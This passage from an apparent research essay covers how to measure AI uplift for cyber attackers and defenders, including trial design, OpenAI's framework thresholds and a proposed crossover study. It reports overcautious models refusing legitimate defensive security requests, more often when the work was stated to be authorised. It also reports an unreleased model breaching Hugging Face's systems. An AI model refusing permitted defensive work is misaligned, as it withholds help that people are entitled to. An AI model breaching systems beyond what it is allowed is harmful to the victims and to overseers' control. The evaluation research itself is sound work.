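RAND finished its human trial in January 2026 and published the results in late May. By then, agents built on models from April could solve all of the trial's challenges. Human trials are harder to keep current than benchmarks, which can be rerun on a new model overnight, because each new trial needs new participants.

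Models can also change during a trial. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was planning a cybersecurity study when the "same exact model" began to refuse more requests. If that happens halfway through a trial, early and late participants will have used different tools. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version until the study ends. Participants in the control group may also cheat by using a chatbot, which is much easier to get than an experimental drug. Some researchers lend out restricted laptops, or let participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty and exclude the data of those who do.

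In trials, refusals make AI look less useful to attackers than it is, because honest volunteers don't try as hard to get around them as attackers would. Refusals do hinder defenders, so a trial of defensive work should include their effect.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems. Models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases, rising to 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that said so and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something risky, but removing the statement from the same requests cut refusals to 13.7%. The models were from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but they are a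 reason for studies of defenders to record refusals.

Participants in the RAND and Yu et al. studies had eight hours. Real vulnerability research can take weeks, much of it spent choosing a target and following leads that go nowhere. A short trial will exaggerate AI's value for the whole job if AI mostly helps people get started, and will miss the benefit if it mostly helps with tedious work in the third week. But a longer trial gives participants more time to compare notes or cheat, and the model is more likely to change before the trial ends.

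### Measures from real work

Records of real work avoid artificial tasks, but nobody decides at random who uses AI.

CVEs credited to AI are easy to count, but the count depends on whether finders mention AI, and it doesn't include the hours they spent. Such counts can also grow much faster than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. The estimate is far below eight because coding is only part of the job, and some of Kwa's colleagues dispute even the doubling. An eightfold rise in CVEs would similarly overstate the productivity gain, since finding flaws is only part of a security researcher's job.

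The time from report to installed fix is closer to what users care about. But an average includes only fixed flaws, which is the same mistake as leaving out people who didn't finish a task. It would have excluded most of the open-source flaws reported through Project Glasswing, which still had no patch in early November. AI can also shorten the work on each fix while lengthening the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. Vendors often don't know when customers install an update, so many figures only cover the time until its release.

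The average time analysts spend on each malware sample they handle can rise even when AI saves time. Suppose a team receives 90 easy samples that take an hour each and 10 hard ones that take ten hours each, an average of 1.9 hours. If an agent takes over all the easy ones, the analysts average 10 hours per sample, although their total work falls from 190 hours to 100. Total hours are a better measure, as long as somebody also checks how much malware the agent misses.

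The number of exploited flaws comes closest to measuring harm, but it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. If it falls, defenders may be patching faster, or attackers may be hiding better. It also rises with the number of attackers and the amount of software, whether or not anyone uses AI.

A researcher in Paskov and colleagues' study suggests using gradual product launches, because companies can rarely give everyone a new tool at once. A security firm with 20 malware teams could randomly choose 10 to get an agent first, then compare the two groups for three months. This would remove most of the confounding at little cost. It works only for defenders, because researchers can't randomly assign which criminals get a tool.

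### How test results become decisions

AI companies use safety frameworks to decide how they must respond to test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for dangerous capabilities, "High" and "Critical". The company may not release a model that reaches "High" until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

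In late 2025, OpenAI began planning as if each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on tests and expert assessments. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met that threshold. It described Critical as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

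That definition concerns what a model can do alone, so an uplift trial can't show directly whether a model meets it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High level for cybersecurity also requires automation, even though models might greatly help human attackers before they can automate attacks. RAND's two studies give this worry little support for novices, because chatbots in 2025 helped them only modestly and agents could do the whole job months later. RAND didn't study expert attackers, who may be different. The commentary also calls the Critical level extremely high. OpenAI applied that level to Astra less than 17 months after *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced that version.

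OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers cyber offence, but takes its definitions of "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk from the two jurisdictions' laws. The two frameworks differ most on unreleased models:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Capabilities at the High and Critical levels | Catastrophic and systemic risks, as the laws define them |
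| Released models | Covered | Covered |
| Unreleased models | Covered during development if they reach Critical | Covered in some cases of internal use, for risks from getting around oversight |

This gap matters because a model can do damage before its release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the framework's levels may change.

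OpenAI's description of Critical doesn't subtract the help a model gives defenders, which the company covers separately in its plans for who should get access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a limited period for giving defenders advanced AI before strong offensive capabilities become widely available.

Measuring attackers' gains separately from defenders' makes sense when deciding how well to guard a model, since faster patches at a browser company don't protect the owner of a digital picture frame. But deciding who gets access depends on how much each side gains, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that cover only attacks leave out any boost to defenders.

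### A trial with attackers and defenders

A trial could measure acceleration among both attackers and defenders with 240 people, split into 60 novices and 60 experts on each side. The researchers would build two fictional devices, perhaps a picture frame and a doorbell, with similar flaws that could not be in any model's training data. Everything would run on an isolated network.

Each person would spend two eight-hour days on one device with an AI agent and two on the other without AI. The researchers would randomize which device each person works on with AI and which device they work on first. Comparing each person's results with and without AI requires fewer people than comparing two separate groups. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses this kind of crossover design to study AI-assisted patching, with a target of 60 developers to detect a medium-sized effect. People who start with the agent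 may learn something from it that they use later without AI, so the researchers should check whether the order affected the results.

Attackers would try to take over the device, with credit for each step. Defenders would get the source code and 20 vulnerability reports, some false, and would have to produce a patched version. A patch that stopped the device from working normally would count as a failure. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has a similar rule in contests where AI agents attack and defend at the same time.

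The researchers would then run every attack against every patched version of the same device. Suppose attackers succeeded in these shares of the pairings:

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20% | 10% |
| Attackers with AI | 50% | 25% |

In this invented case, a study of attackers alone would show that AI raised their success rate from 20% to 50%, and a study of defenders alone would show that AI cut the attackers' success rate from 20% to 10%. When both sides have AI, attackers succeed in 25% of pairings, so AI helps them slightly more than it helps defenders. The researchers could make the same table for other combinations, such as novice attackers against expert defenders.

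The study should end with a live round in which some of the attackers and defenders face each other, because testing recorded attacks against finished patches doesn't measure how each side adapts to the other.

The study could pay experts $150 an hour, as METR did in its first trial, to persuade them to work without AI for two days. If it also paid novices $50 an hour, participants' pay for the main sessions would cost $768,000, though recruiting 120 experts might be harder than raising that money.

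The AI developer would have to keep the model unchanged throughout. Half of the participants would use it with its public safeguards and half with its cyber safeguards off, which would show how much refusals hinder each side. The agent would also attempt every task ten times on its own. When a new model came out, the researchers could repeat only those solo runs. If the new agent alone did better than people had done with the old one, they would know that the human results were out of date.

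Two days is still short for this kind of research, and nobody in the study would have to choose a target. But without running more sessions, the researchers could vary how soon patches reach customers, which matters in real life. The table assumes that customers install the patches before the attacks start. If they took a month, attackers who needed only two days would succeed just as often whether or not the defenders had AI.
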